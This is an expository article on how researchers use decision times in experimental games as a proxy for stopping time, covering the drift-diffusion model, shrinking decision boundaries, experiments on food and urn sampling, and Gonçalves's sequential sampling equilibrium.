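# Decision Time as a Measure of Stopping Time in Experimental Games

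## What is recorded and what it is taken to measure

Decision time in an experimental game is the interval between the moment a choice appears on a player's screen and the moment the player responds. Many papers call it response time or reaction time. Economists and psychologists often use it as a proxy for stopping time, the unobservable moment when the player stops gathering information and settles on an action. If the proxy is good, researchers can use decision times to infer how hard a choice was, how strongly the player preferred one action to another, and perhaps how likely the choice was to be right. Whether the proxy is good depends on assumptions that studies do not always state.

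### A matching game on a screen

Friedman and Ward (2019), in *Stochastic Choice and Noisy Beliefs in Games*, had 164 students at Columbia and Barnard play a family of small games on laboratory computers. Two players choose at the same time, without seeing each other's choice. Player 1 picks U or D (up or down, the rows of a table) and player 2 picks L or R. Player 1 wins points when the choices match (U with L or D with R), and player 2 wins points when they do not. In one version the points are as follows, with player 1's first:

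| | Player 2 picks L | Player 2 picks R |
|---|---|---|
| Player 1 picks U | 80, 0 | 0, 20 |
| Player 1 picks D | 0, 20 | 20, 0 |

Each point is a one-percent chance of winning $10, so player 1 has an 80% chance of the prize after earning 80 points by matching on U and L. The experimenters changed only this payoff across the six versions of the game, setting it as low as 1 point.

In economics, a game consists of a set of players, the actions available to each, and a payoff for each player at every combination of actions. The payoff is a number that is supposed to represent everything the player cares about, which is a large assumption.

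A best response is the action with the highest expected payoff, given a belief about what the other player will do. Suppose player 1 thinks that player 2 will pick L with probability q. Then the expected payoff is 80q points from U and 20(1 − q) points from D. The two are equal when q is 0.2, which is player 1's indifference point. Player 1's best response is U if q is higher and D if it is lower. Player 2's payoffs are symmetric, so player 2's indifference point is a 0.5 probability of U.

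Neither player has a dominant action here, meaning one that beats the alternative whatever the other player does. Friedman and Ward did include a few games that have one. In one game, U earned player 1 either 6 or 0 points, depending on player 2's choice, while D earned 8 or 20. D is better in both cases, so player 1 doesn't need to form a view about the opponent.

A Nash equilibrium is a set of strategies, one for each player, in which every strategy is a best response to the others. The matching game has no equilibrium in definite actions, because in every cell one of the players would have done better by switching. Its only equilibrium is in mixed strategies, in which players choose with fixed probabilities. In the 80-point version, player 2 picks L 20% of the time, which makes player 1 indifferent, and player 1 picks U half the time, which makes player 2 indifferent. The students came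 fairly close, picking L 27% of the time and U 50% of the time. They were much further off when the 80 was reduced to 1, picking L 74% of the time when the equilibrium rate was about 95%.

For each round, the software records the student's action and a time in seconds. In the second part of the session, it also records the student's belief, which she first typed in as the percentage chance that an opponent had picked a particular action. The record does not show what the student considered, in what order, or when she made up her mind.

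Studies define response time differently. Friedman and Ward measure it from the start of the round to the moment the student finalises the stated belief, and nobody could submit an answer in the first 10 seconds. More often, it is measured up to the final, committed choice. Spiliopoulos and Ortmann (2017), in *The BCD of response time analysis in experimental economics*, a review of the field, note that any computerised experiment can collect response times at almost no cost and without subjects noticing, which must explain part of their popularity. *When Is Prosocial Behavior Intuitive?* (2026) records one time for each of 528 people on the choice page of a distribution game. The times average 18.5 seconds and range from 3 to 168, with most people quick and a few very slow. The study treats them as a proxy for the processing that went into the decision.

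### Stopping times

Player 1 might try to predict what player 2 will do by recalling how people have behaved in similar situations. Each recollection is one observation, either L or R, and after each she can act or keep recalling. Her stopping time is the number of observations she has made when she stops, provided that her rule for stopping uses only what she has seen so far. Such rules include "stop as soon as L or R leads by three", "stop after ten observations, whatever they are", and "make no observations". "Stop just before the first L" does not qualify, because she would have to see the next observation to know when to stop.

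Formally, let y₁, y₂, … be the observations. A random variable τ, with values 0, 1, 2, … or infinity (if the player never stops), is a stopping time if, for every t, the observations y₁, …, yₜ determine whether τ ≤ t. Gonçalves (2020), in *Sequential Sampling Equilibrium*, applies this definition to players who sample their opponents' behaviour before acting, and interprets the stopping time as the decision time.

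The condition allows the length of a sample to reveal something about its content. Under the lead-by-three rule, a player who stopped after three observations has seen three of the same kind. One who stopped after fifteen has seen nine of one kind and six of the other, which is much weaker support for the same conclusion. An outsider who knew the rule and when the player stopped could therefore learn something about the evidence without seeing it. The stopping time would tell the outsider nothing under the stop-after-ten rule, because every sample has the same length.

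The statistician Abraham Wald developed the mathematics of stopping in the 1940s, in *Sequential Tests of Statistical Hypotheses* (1945) and a 1947 book, for someone who must decide between two hypotheses and need not fix the number of observations in advance. Arrow, Blackwell and Girshick (1949), in *Bayes and Minimax Solutions of Sequential Decision Problems*, studied a decision maker who at each stage either acts or pays for another observation, and who also incurs a loss for acting wrongly. Fudenberg, Strack and Strzalecki (2018), in *Speed, Accuracy, and the Optimal Timing of Choices*, credit Stone in 1960 and Edwards in 1965 with bringing these models into psychology, where researchers had been timing mental stages since Donders in 1868. Ratcliff's 1978 paper became the classic reference for the drift-diffusion model, in which evidence fluctuates randomly around a steady drift until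 it reaches one of two boundaries. Economists took up decision times later. Coricelli, Polonio and Vostroknutov, in *The process of choice in games*, name one early exception, a 1993 study by Wilcox, who timed people choosing between lotteries and treated the time as a sign of decision cost.

In Wald's statistical work, the tester can count his own observations, but in Ratcliff's psychology experiments, the experimenter sees only a response and the time it took, and has to infer the evidence and the count from those.

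### Four premises

The claim that decision time measures stopping time, and that the measure is worth having, depends on four premises. A reader can accept some of them and reject others.

1. Players gather information step by step, and what they have gathered so far determines when they stop. A student who scans the table for the biggest number and picks its row also takes time, but her seconds measure a search of the screen.
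2. Recorded time equals stopping time plus a remainder, and the remainder is unrelated to the choice. The remainder, or non-decision time, includes reading and clicking. Since a stopping time in the mathematical sense counts observations, the premise also needs observations to turn into seconds at a steady rate.
3. The people and the problems that an analyst pools are alike enough. Otherwise a gap in average time between two actions may be a composition effect: different people, or different problems, lie behind each action.
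4. The player's rule for stopping links time to accuracy, or to closeness to indifference. The lead-by-three rule and the stop-after-ten rule both satisfy the definition of a stopping time, and only under the first does a long wait indicate thin evidence.

Friedman and Ward's experiment gives some reason to doubt these assumptions, because it made students wait at least 10 seconds before submitting a choice. A student who settled on D in the fourth second and one who settled on it in the ninth can both have a recorded time of just over ten seconds, so the data miss the variation that a sampling model is meant to explain. Gonçalves, who uses these data to test predictions about stopping times, concedes that the forced wait "may undermine the exercise".

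Their data also show why pooling needs care. Students playing as player 1 took longer than those playing as player 2 in all six versions of the game. The experimenters assigned the roles at random, so the gap is unlikely to come from differences between the students, but the two roles pose different problems. Friedman and Ward suggest that player 1 goes through more steps of reasoning, because player 2 need only notice player 1's tempting 80, whereas player 1 has to think about how player 2 will react to it. This explanation is plausible, but it does not obviously involve sampling. Working through the steps of an argument and accumulating noisy evidence both take time, and average times alone cannot show which the players were doing.

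This design is still better than most on the third premise. Each student who stated beliefs played each version of the game seven times, so an analyst can compare the same student's slow and fast choices in the same game. When a study records only one time per person, as *When Is Prosocial Behavior Intuitive?* does, it is hard to tell whether a person was slow on that choice or is slow in general.

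### What counts as a correct choice

The fourth premise mentions accuracy, which is the probability of choosing the option that is in fact better for the player. Accuracy is easy to measure in a perception task, because the experimenter knows which of two lights was brighter. It is already harder to measure when people choose between snacks. Fudenberg and colleagues count a choice as correct if the person picked the item she had rated higher beforehand. If there are no ratings, they treat the item she picks more often as the correct choice.

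In a game, the better option depends on what other players do, and there may not be one. If both players follow the mixed equilibrium of the matching game, each is indifferent between the options, so neither can make a mistake, however long they deliberate. Researchers have three standards for judging a choice, and these conflict with one another.

The clearest standard for judging whether a choice is an error is the dominant action, since it requires no belief about the opponent. But few games have a dominant action, and in those that do, often only one player has one. In the game where D earns player 1 either 8 or 20 points, player 2's better action is L against D and R against U, so the standard applies only to player 1's choices, which are half the total. The standard also assumes that players care only about their own payoffs. In a public goods game, where each player divides money between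 a private account and a common pot, keeping everything usually earns a player the most money whatever the others do. A player who cares about what the others receive may still contribute some without making an error.

A second standard is the best response to actual play. In the 80-point matching game, opponents picked L 27% of the time, which is above player 1's indifference point, so U was the better action. It earned 21.6 points on average, against 14.6 for D. By this standard, about half of the first-stage choices in the role of player 1 were wrong. That seems a harsh way to judge students who received no feedback and so could not have learned the 27%. The standard can't be used to judge player 2's choices, because opponents picked U half the time, and L and R then earn the same.

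By the third standard, an action is correct if it was a best response to the player's own stated belief. A student who stated 15% for L should pick D, which she expects to earn 17 points against 12 for U, even though D is a mistake when judged by actual play. The example is realistic, since the median belief among player 1 students was 20%, the point at which U and D have equal expected payoffs. Over all six versions, Friedman and Ward found that 64% of player 1's actions and 85% of player 2's were best responses to stated beliefs. For player 1 the rate was 74% in the 80-point version and 54% in the two versions with the smallest prizes for matching on U and L, which is statistically indistinguishable from random choice.

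Some of the shortfall probably comes from unstable beliefs rather than mistakes. When students faced the same game five times with no new information, the gap between a student's highest and lowest stated belief averaged 23 percentage points. Wolff and Folli (2024) made some people's beliefs more uncertain and found that those people more often acted against the belief they stated. A choice that contradicts a player's stated belief may fit the belief the player held a few seconds later.

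Asking players to state their beliefs can also change how they play. In the 80-point game, 50% of player 1 students picked U before anyone had asked about beliefs and 38% did afterwards, while a comparison group that never stated beliefs showed no reliable shift. Rutström and Wilcox (2008) found a similar effect in a repeated game of this type, again only for the player with lopsided payoffs. They also found that beliefs inferred from opponents' past actions could predict a player's choices better than the player's stated beliefs.

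The best-response calculations above also assume that 80 points are worth exactly four times as much as 20. Friedman and Ward could reject this for 37 of the 54 player 1 students who stated beliefs, and for 31 of those 37 the larger prizes counted for less than their face value. With the curvature they estimate for the whole group, player 1's indifference point in the 80-point game rises from 20% to roughly 44%. D then becomes the best response to actual play, so the choices that had counted as mistakes become correct. It is unclear what the curvature represents, because the experimenters paid in chances of a prize to keep attitudes to risk out of the results. Plotting accuracy against decision time still requires an indifference point, and moving that point changes whether a good share of the choices count as correct.

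The choice of standard also matters for theory. In Gonçalves's model, a player who stops sampling always takes the best action given her beliefs at that point. Her accuracy by the third standard is therefore 100% at every decision time. She can make mistakes only by the second standard, when an unlucky sample has given her inaccurate beliefs about her opponents. If slow choices match stated beliefs less often than fast ones, sampling alone cannot explain the difference. Some noise must have entered after the player stopped sampling, either in her action or in the belief she reported.

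## How the drift-diffusion model links speed to accuracy

In many experiments, the choices that happen to take longer are less often correct, even though a player who samples for longer has more evidence. The drift-diffusion model can account for both facts. A choice can be slow because the problem is hard, because the player is cautious, or because the evidence happened to build up slowly, and accuracy differs among these cases.

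### Evidence, drift and boundaries

Suppose a player must choose between two options, one of which is better for her. She gathers evidence one piece at a time. Each piece is a number, positive if it favours the better option and negative if it favours the worse one, and she keeps a running total that starts at zero. She stops and takes the better option if the total reaches +A first, or the worse one if it reaches −A first. The analyst assigns these signs, and the player doesn't know which boundary belongs to which option. *The effect of stimulus strength on the speed and accuracy* (Palmer, Huk and Shadlen, 2005) explains that this random walk becomes a diffusion, which moves continuously, when the pieces become very small and very frequent.

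Over a short interval dt, the total changes by m·dt plus a random amount with mean zero and variance s²·dt, where m is the drift and s is the noise. Without boundaries, the total after time t would have a mean of mt and a standard deviation of s√t. The mean grows faster than the standard deviation, so further evidence helps. The stopping time is the moment the total hits a boundary.

Two formulas describe how such a player performs:

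Accuracy = 1 / (1 + exp(−2mA/s²))

Mean stopping time = (A/m) × tanh(mA/s²)

Here tanh is the hyperbolic tangent, which rises from 0 toward 1 as its argument grows from zero. *Explicit moments of decision times for single- and double-threshold drift-diffusion processes* (Srivastava, Holmes and Simen, 2016) gives equivalent expressions, as well as formulas for the spread of decision times.

To derive the accuracy formula, we can imagine an observer who sees the total and knows the size of the drift but not its direction. If she starts with even odds, then after seeing a total of x, her odds that the drift is positive are exp(2mx/s²) to one. At the boundary, x equals A, so the odds of a correct choice are exp(2mA/s²) to one. Converting these odds into a probability gives the first formula.

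The total moves by m per unit of time on average, so the mean stopping time equals the average total at stopping divided by m. The total at stopping is A for a correct choice and −A for an error, so its average is A times the difference between the share of correct choices and the share of errors. That difference equals tanh(mA/s²).

The table below sets s to 1. The unit of time is arbitrary.

| Drift m | Boundary A | Accuracy | Mean stopping time |
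|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1 | 50% | 1.00 |
| 0.25 | 1 | 62% | 0.98 |
| 1 | 1 | 88% | 0.76 |
| 2 | 1 | 98% | 0.48 |
| 1 | 1.5 | 95% | 1.36 |
| 2 | 1.5 | 99.8% | 0.75 |

### Hard problems and cautious players

A lower drift represents a harder problem, which players answer more slowly and less accurately. With the boundary at 1, lowering the drift from 2 to 0.25 cuts accuracy from 98% to 62% and doubles the mean time. The speed-accuracy trade-off comes from the boundary, which is higher for more cautious players. With the drift at 1, raising the boundary from 1 to 1.5 increases accuracy from 88% to 95% and the mean time from 0.76 to 1.36.

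These two relations are easy to confuse. Slow choices can be less accurate even when the trade-off holds, because they may come from harder problems. Researchers also can't separate difficulty from caution using average time alone. A player with a boundary of 1.5 and a drift of 2 takes 0.75 on average, almost exactly as long as a player with a boundary of 1 and a drift of 1, but the first is almost never wrong and the second errs about one time in eight.

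Mean decision time also changes little with difficulty when problems are hard. As drift increases from 0 to 0.25, accuracy rises by 12 percentage points, but mean time falls by only 2%. Palmer and colleagues calculate that when accuracy reaches 75%, halfway between chance and perfection, mean time is still 91% of the way from its minimum to its maximum. Mean times vary strongly with difficulty mainly among problems that players usually get right.

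Palmer and colleagues illustrate the model with an earlier experiment by Roitman and Shadlen, in which monkeys watched a cloud of moving dots and looked left or right to report its direction. The monkeys were faster and more accurate when a larger share of the dots moved together. If the drift is proportional to that share, the model can account for how both accuracy and mean response time vary using three numbers per monkey (a boundary, a sensitivity to motion and a non-decision time). This is a fairly demanding test, because the same boundary and sensitivity have to fit both measures. In a game, an experimenter cannot control the drift as directly, since it presumably depends on the player's beliefs about her opponent as well as on the payoffs.

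Individual decision times vary widely around the averages these formulas give. With drift, noise and boundary all equal to 1, the variance formula of Srivastava and colleagues gives a standard deviation of 0.58 around the mean of 0.76. At a drift of 0.25, it gives 0.80 around a mean of 0.98. These distributions overlap so much that one decision time is very weak evidence of whether a problem was easy or hard for the person choosing, even if every assumption of the model is true.

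Stopping at a boundary uses time efficiently. In *The Physics of Optimal Decision Making*, Bogacz, Brown and colleagues describe the model as the statistically optimal procedure, the most accurate for a given speed and the fastest for a given accuracy. Suppose the player with drift 1 instead always stopped at 0.76 and chose whichever option was ahead. She would take the same time on average but be right 81% of the time instead of 88%. With the boundary, she stops early when the evidence is already strong and takes longer when it is weak.

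The best boundary height depends on the value of time. *Optimizing sequential decisions in the drift-diffusion model* (2018) measures performance by the reward rate, which is accuracy divided by the sum of the mean stopping time and the delay before the next trial. With drift and noise of 1 and a delay of 2, a player who guesses at once gets 0.25 correct answers per unit of time. She gets 0.33 with a boundary of 0.75, but only 0.28 with a boundary of 1.5. Someone who plays a game only once has no next trial to reach, so her cost of time must come from something else, such as effort or boredom. The experimenter does not observe this cost.

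### Early and late stops on the same problem

The same player facing the same problem will sometimes stop early and sometimes late, purely because of noise. If the boundaries are constant, her late choices are as accurate as her early ones. With drift, noise and boundary all equal to 1, she is right 88% of the time whether she stops at 0.2 or at 2. Her correct choices and her errors also take equally long on average.

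Fudenberg and colleagues prove a more general result for a boundary b(t), where the player stops at time t if the total has reached +b(t) or −b(t). Accuracy rises with decision time exactly when the boundary rises over time, falls exactly when the boundary falls, and is constant exactly when the boundary is constant.

The proof calculates the odds that a choice made at time t is correct. Let d be the drift. The total is the difference between two signals, one for each option and each with noise a, so its variance grows by 2a² per unit of time. The odds are then exp(d·b(t)/a²) to one.

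To see why, we can first ignore what happened before t. The total at time t has a normal distribution with mean dt and variance 2a²t. Dividing its density at +b(t) by its density at −b(t) gives exp(d·b(t)/a²). This ratio depends on t only through b(t), because over a longer time the drift carries the total further upwards but more noise also accumulates.

The player must also not have hit a boundary before t. A path with a given end point is called a Brownian bridge, and the chance that it stayed inside the boundaries does not depend on the drift. The boundaries are mirror images, so this chance is the same whether the path ends at +b(t) or −b(t). The condition therefore multiplies both sides of the odds by the same factor and leaves their ratio unchanged.

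In the remaining expression, only b(t) can change over time. If the boundary starts at 1.5 and shrinks to 0.5, a player whose drift m and noise s both equal 1 is right 95% of the time when she stops at the start and 73% when she stops once the boundary has reached 0.5. When she stops later, she has made more observations, but the evidence from them is more evenly balanced.

*Stochastic Choice and Optimal Sequential Sampling* (Fudenberg, Strack and Strzalecki, 2015), an earlier version of the paper, considers a player whom the experimenter interrupts at a time unrelated to her evidence. Her accuracy must rise with time. With drift and noise of 1, it is 69% after 0.25 units of time, 84% after 1 and 98% after 4. A player who chooses when to stop does so when her evidence strongly favors one option. Under a constant boundary, this selection exactly offsets the gain from longer sampling, so her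 accuracy is the same whenever she stops.

### Why the boundary should shrink

Whether a player should use a constant boundary depends on what she knows before she starts. Suppose the earlier player, who recalls her opponents' past choices and stops as soon as L or R leads by three, is sure that opponents pick one of the two actions 60% of the time and is unsure only which one. A lead of three for L then makes the odds 3.4 to one that L is the common action, or a probability of 77%. The probability is the same whether she has seen three L's in a row or nine L's and six R's, because six of the L's cancel the six R's.

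Now suppose she regards every frequency of L among her opponents as equally likely. Three L's in a row leave her 94% confident that L is the more common action. Nine L's and six R's leave her only 77% confident, because they suggest opponents pick L and R about equally often. So a lead of three is weaker support after a long wait only if the player was unsure beforehand how lopsided her opponents' choices are.

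The same contrast separates two versions of the drift-diffusion model. In the classical version, the player knows how much the options differ in value but not which is better. If her accumulated evidence is close to zero after a long time, she attributes this to noise and is effectively back where she started, so the same boundary is optimal at every moment.

Fudenberg and colleagues study a player who does not know the difference either. She believes each option's value is drawn from a normal distribution with variance σ₀², and she pays a constant cost c per unit of time. She maximizes the expected value of the option she picks minus the cost of sampling. If her total evidence is still close to zero after a long time, she concludes that the options are worth about the same, so there is little to gain from finding out which is better.

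She also has a second reason to settle for less. After time t, the variance of her belief about each option is 1/(1/σ₀² + t/a²), whatever she has observed. As time passes, each new observation therefore changes her beliefs less, but its cost stays the same. When the player knows the size of the difference but is unsure how informative her signals are, only this second reason applies. Bather showed in 1962 that the boundary then shrinks towards zero at a rate of 1/√t. When the difference is unknown, it shrinks faster, at a rate of 1/t.

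For late times, a simple formula approximates the optimal boundary:

b(t) ≈ 1 / (2c(1/σ₀² + t/a²))

With c at 0.05 and both σ₀ and a at 1, the formula gives a boundary of 1 after 9 units of time and 0.5 after 19. The exact boundary, however, can rise early on before it falls, so even an optimal player's accuracy on one particular problem may increase for a while.

### Pooling problems

Fudenberg and colleagues get a firmer prediction for data pooled across many problems. They prove that, for an optimal player with correct prior beliefs, pooled accuracy never rises with decision time. Longer sampling raises accuracy by providing more information, but two selection effects make early choices more accurate. A player who happens to receive clear signals stops early and is usually right. Clear signals are also more common on easy problems, so easy problems are overrepresented among early choices.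 For an optimal player with correct priors, these two effects together are always at least as strong as the gain from information.

Accuracy can decline with decision time even when the boundary is constant, because easy problems tend to be decided sooner. Suppose that half of a player's problems have a drift of 2 and half have a drift of 0.25, with noise and a constant boundary both equal to 1. On each kind of problem, her errors take exactly as long on average as her correct choices. Across all the problems, however, her correct choices average 0.68 and her errors 0.96, because nearly all the errors come from the hard problems. An analyst who did not know about the two kinds of problem could easily mistake this composition effect for a loss of patience.

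Fudenberg and colleagues state the general condition for normally distributed drifts: pooled accuracy falls whenever the product of b(t) and the standard deviation of the player's beliefs at time t falls. Because that standard deviation always shrinks over time, the boundary would have to grow, eventually in proportion to √t, to keep pooled accuracy constant. Declining accuracy is therefore a robust prediction of sampling models, but it is weak evidence for a shrinking boundary because a constant boundary predicts it too.

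The result requires the player's prior beliefs to match the problems she faces. That seems reasonable for someone choosing between familiar snacks, but less so for a student in the first round of an unfamiliar game. The result also applies within a class of problems and may not hold when different classes are pooled. For example, Fudenberg and colleagues expect people to spend longer choosing between two houses than between two lunches that differ by the same amount in value, because the values of houses vary more.

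The faster people in a sample will be less accurate if the cost of time varies enough between them, even though each person's own faster choices are more accurate. A player with a higher cost of time stops earlier and is no more accurate at any given stopping time. Fudenberg and colleagues point to studies of cognitive reflection tasks, short puzzles with a tempting wrong answer, in which people who respond more quickly are less often correct.

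The prediction of declining accuracy comes from combining optimal stopping with particular assumptions about beliefs and costs, including a constant cost. Fudenberg and colleagues show that for any finite boundary, whether rising, falling or irregular, some pattern of costs over time makes it optimal (their proof lets the player stop only at a finite set of moments). Decision times do not reveal the costs, so an analyst who can choose the cost function freely can call almost any data optimal, which bears on whether such models can be refuted.

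### Fitting the boundary to food choices

Fudenberg and colleagues tested the shape of the boundary on data that Krajbich, Armel and Rangel had collected from 39 people who had agreed not to eat for three hours. Each person rated 70 foods from −10 to +10, made about 100 choices between pairs of them, and at the end ate the food chosen in one randomly selected trial. Fudenberg and colleagues used the difference between the two ratings as the drift.

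They first compared a constant boundary with one of the form 1/(g + ht), estimating g and h for each person. The second has the shape of the approximately optimal boundary and becomes constant when h is zero. They could reject the constant boundary for 36 of the 39 people. They then tried an exponentially shrinking boundary, g·exp(−ht), which other researchers had used, and reported that 1/(g + ht) fitted better for 30 people.

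*Online Appendix to Speed, Accuracy, and the Optimal Timing of Choices* (Fudenberg, Strack and Strzalecki, 2018) lists the results for each person, which give a very slightly different count. The likelihood is higher under 1/(g + ht) for 29 people and under the exponential for 8. The two are tied for the other 2 people, for whom a constant boundary does just as well. For 7 of the 37 people without a tie, the difference is less than one unit of log-likelihood, which is too small to mean much. These data therefore provide much stronger evidence that boundaries shrink than evidence about how they do so.

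In a simpler check, Fudenberg and colleagues compared each person's average times directly and found that only 12 of the 39 were significantly slower when they chose the food they had rated lower. One of them averaged 1.8 seconds for correct choices and 3.0 seconds for errors. Seven people were slower when they were correct, though none significantly. Errors were rare for many people, so these comparisons have little statistical power, which may fully explain the gap between 12 and 36.

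The model treats the difference in ratings as the exact drift, but people's ratings surely contain some error. Two pairs of foods with the same difference in ratings can therefore have different true drifts, and pooling them makes accuracy decline with decision time even if the boundary is constant. Some of the boundary's apparent shrinkage may instead come from this error.

Fudenberg and colleagues describe an experiment by Bhui that avoids the problem. Subjects judged whether more dots were moving left or right, and their pay was proportional to the number moving in the direction they chose. The experimenter therefore knew both the correct answer and the difference in payoff. Quicker decisions were again more accurate, and the boundary 1/(g + ht) again fitted better than a constant one.

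### When sampling is visible

In all these experiments, the analyst can't observe the player's evidence and infers the boundary from choices and decision times. In *Learning to hesitate*, Descamps, Massoni and Page showed the evidence on a screen, so they could count how much evidence each person had seen before stopping and compare it with the optimum.

They told 162 students in Australia that a computer had picked one of two urns with equal probability. One urn held six white balls and four black, and the other four white and six black. The computer drew a ball every two seconds, showed it, and put it back, until the student stopped it and guessed the urn. A correct guess earned 20 Australian dollars and a wrong one nothing. Each ball cost 10 cents, 50 cents or a dollar, depending on the group, and students had ten dollars per round to spend on balls. Everyone played 80 rounds, one of which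 counted for payment.

Because the students knew the contents of both urns, this is the classical problem with a known difference, and the optimal rule is essentially a constant boundary. A risk-neutral person does best to stop when one colour leads by five if a ball costs 10 cents, by two if it costs 50 cents, and after a single ball if it costs a dollar.

| Cost per ball | Optimal average number of balls | Observed average |
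|---|---|---|
| 10 cents | 19.1 | 9.4 |
| 50 cents | 3.8 | 6.6 |
| 1 dollar | 1 | 4.2 |

Students sampled too little when information was cheap and too much when it was expensive. Descamps and colleagues estimate that this cost them between 10% and 25% of their potential payoff. Only 6.8% of decisions came at exactly the optimal moment, and only 23.5% came within one ball of it. The students still picked the urn their evidence favored about 96% of the time, and they sampled less when balls cost more. Attitudes to risk do not seem to explain the errors, since students classed as risk neutral in a separate test did no better than the rest.

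Over the 80 rounds, students who paid 50 cents or a dollar moved closer to the optimum, and by the end the dollar group was about one ball away from it on average. Those who paid 10 cents did not improve. They might not notice their mistake because a student who stops at a lead of three is still right most of the time, and nothing on the screen shows her what a few more cheap balls would have been worth.

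In the published version, Descamps, Massoni and Page (2021) attribute the pattern to Fechner errors, which are random errors in comparing the value of stopping with the value of going on. These errors can skew the results even if they favor neither choice. When the best plan is to stop after one ball, a mistake can only lead to more sampling, but when the best plan takes 19 balls on average, each ball before the end is another chance to stop too soon.

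These findings make it hard to infer sampling costs from decision times. People stop sooner when sampling costs more, as the theory predicts, but they adjust less than optimal players would. As the price per ball rises tenfold, the average number of balls falls from 9.4 to 4.2, whereas optimal players would go from 19.1 to 1. The number of balls is almost equivalent to decision time here because the balls arrive at a steady rate. An analyst who assumed optimal stopping would therefore infer that students paying a dollar per ball were paying roughly 50 cents.

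### Where the model fits risky choices badly

Games also involve risk, and the drift-diffusion model has a mixed record with risky choices. Hellmann and Pachur (2026), in *When does the drift diffusion model fail in risky choice?*, collected 14 public datasets with 1,388 participants and 199,157 choices. They let the drift depend on how much better one option was according to cumulative prospect theory, a standard account of how people weigh the sizes and probabilities of gains and losses. The model then predicts that people choose an option faster when they prefer it more strongly.

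Hellmann and Pachur report that the drift-diffusion model fit rather poorly both when participants accepted or rejected a single gamble and when they chose between two simple lotteries. It fit satisfactorily when they chose between two lotteries that each had more than one non-zero outcome. Preferences estimated with decision times agreed fairly closely with those estimated from choices alone (the concordance was between 0.73 and 0.87), even where the model described the times badly. Sensible estimates of preferences therefore do not show that the model has described decision times well.

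Hellmann and Pachur think a fuller account has to include how people take in the information as well as how they weigh it. This step may be part of the trouble with simple lotteries, where there is so little to weigh that reading could take up much of the time. The matching game may raise a similar concern, since each of player 1's actions has only one non-zero outcome. The comparison is loose, because player 1 isn't told the probabilities, as she would be in a lottery, and has to work them out by thinking about player 2.

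## Stopping times when the unknown is another player

In the matching game, player 1 estimates how likely player 2 is to pick L, while player 2 makes the same kind of estimate about player 1. Gonçalves bases a theory of decision times on this problem. Each player gathers evidence about how opponents behave, and in equilibrium, this evidence must match what opponents do.

### Sampling an opponent

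Suppose a fraction q of the people in the role of player 2 pick L. Player 1 does not know q, but she has a prior, a probability distribution over its possible values. She can observe the actions of randomly picked player 2s, one at a time, at a cost of c each. She updates her belief by Bayes' rule after each observation, and when she stops, she takes the action with the highest expected payoff.

To decide when to stop, she compares two values. Let v(μ) be the expected payoff of her best action under belief μ, and let V(μ) be the value of holding that belief while she is still free to sample. Then

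V(μ) = max{ v(μ), E[V(μ′)] − c }

where μ′ is her belief after one more observation. She stops as soon as v(μ) is at least as large as the other term. Because V appears on both sides, she takes into account any later observations that the next one might make worthwhile.

Choices are random in this model because two players with the same prior and the same cost can see different samples, not because they make mistakes or deliberately randomize. For any q, player 1's stopping rule determines the frequency p with which people in her role pick U. Player 2's rule likewise determines the frequency q of L for any p. In a sequential sampling equilibrium, each frequency results from the other, so players sample the same behavior that their sampling produces. Gonçalves proves that every game with finitely many players and actions has such an equilibrium. The matching game has only one, provided both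 players sample at least once.

The proof needs a prior that gives some weight to every possible frequency. Gonçalves describes a player who violates this condition. Her opponent has three actions, A, B and C, and always plays C. She is certain that he plays C a third of the time, and is unsure only whether he plays A or B more often. She learns nothing about this from observing C, so her belief never changes. If each observation reduces her payoff by little enough, she samples forever, always expecting the next one to be informative. A player who considered every frequency possible would notice that C kept coming up, and Gonçalves shows that she must stop within a fixed number of observations.

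In earlier models by Osborne and Rubinstein, players also sample their opponents' behavior, but they take a fixed number of observations. Every decision then takes equally long, and time has no relation to choice. *Sequential Sampling and Equilibrium* (Gonçalves, 2020), the first version of the paper, points out that a fixed sample also cannot grow when more is at stake.

### Where the observations come from

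Gonçalves suggests that an observation might be a memory of how someone behaved in a similar situation, a step of reasoning about what the opponent will do, a friend's report, or literal data, as when an infrequent bidder looks up past auctions. In each case, he assumes that the observations come from the distribution of actions that opponents are using now.

This assumption is reasonable for the auction bidder, and Gonçalves provides a foundation for cases like hers. In his model, a new population of players arrives each period, samples the record of earlier play, chooses actions, and leaves. Their choices then join the record. If the record converges, it converges to a sequential sampling equilibrium. He proves that it converges in two-player, two-action games with a single Nash equilibrium.

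A one-shot laboratory game has no such record, and Friedman and Ward's students received no feedback, so they could not build one. A student might remember playing rock-paper-scissors, but she can infer little from that about how often other students pick L when there is an 80 in the corner of the table. If her memories suggest 50% and the true figure is 27%, she may still sample and stop sensibly, but her samples do not reflect her opponents' behavior. Gonçalves calls stationarity "a strong assumption" and accepts that it may be unwarranted where a theory without equilibrium describes behavior better.

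Most of Gonçalves's results about a single player do not require stationarity. They take the frequency she samples as given, and they hold whether that frequency describes her opponents or only her memories. Stationarity is essential for predicting that a change in player 1's payoffs will alter player 2's decision time, because player 2 can react to a change in player 1's behavior only if it shows up in her samples.

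### A best-of-three rule

Suppose two players each choose 1 or 0, and one of them earns x if her action matches her opponent's and nothing otherwise. She starts with a uniform prior, regarding every frequency of 1 as equally likely. After n observations, k of them 1s, she estimates the probability of a 1 as (k + 1)/(n + 2).

| Observations so far | Estimated probability of 1 | Expected payoff if she stops |
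|---|---|---|
| None | 1/2 | 0.500x |
| One 1 | 2/3 | 0.667x |
| Two 1s | 3/4 | 0.750x |
| One of each | 1/2 | 0.500x |
| Two 1s and one 0 | 3/5 | 0.600x |

We can find her best rule by working backwards. If she has seen one of each, a third observation breaks the tie and raises her expected payoff from 0.5x to 0.6x. She should buy it if it costs less than 0.1x.

Now suppose she has seen only a single 1. If she stops, she gets 0.667x. If she goes on, she has a two-thirds chance of seeing another 1, after which she stops with 0.75x. She has a one-third chance of seeing a 0, after which she makes one more observation to break the tie and ends with 0.6x. On average, she gets 0.7x and makes 4/3 further observations. Going on is therefore better if 0.7x − 4c/3 exceeds 0.667x, which means c must be below 0.025x.

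If she has seen two 1s and one 0, a fourth observation can't change her choice by itself, because a 0 would only bring her back to a tie. It helps only if it is a 0, which has probability 2/5, and she then makes a fifth observation, which is worth x/14. The expected gain is about 0.0286x and the expected cost is 1.4c, so she should continue only if c is below about 0.0204x. After two identical observations, she has even less reason to continue.

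When an observation costs between about 0.0204x and 0.025x, her best rule is therefore to sample until she has seen one action twice, and then choose that action. She makes two observations if the first two agree and three if they don't.

This rule depends on her looking ahead. A myopic player, who considers only the value of the next observation, would stop after a single 1, because the next observation alone never gives her a strict reason to switch. Gonçalves shows that myopic players can fail to approach Nash equilibrium even when sampling becomes almost free, whereas forward-looking players always approach it.

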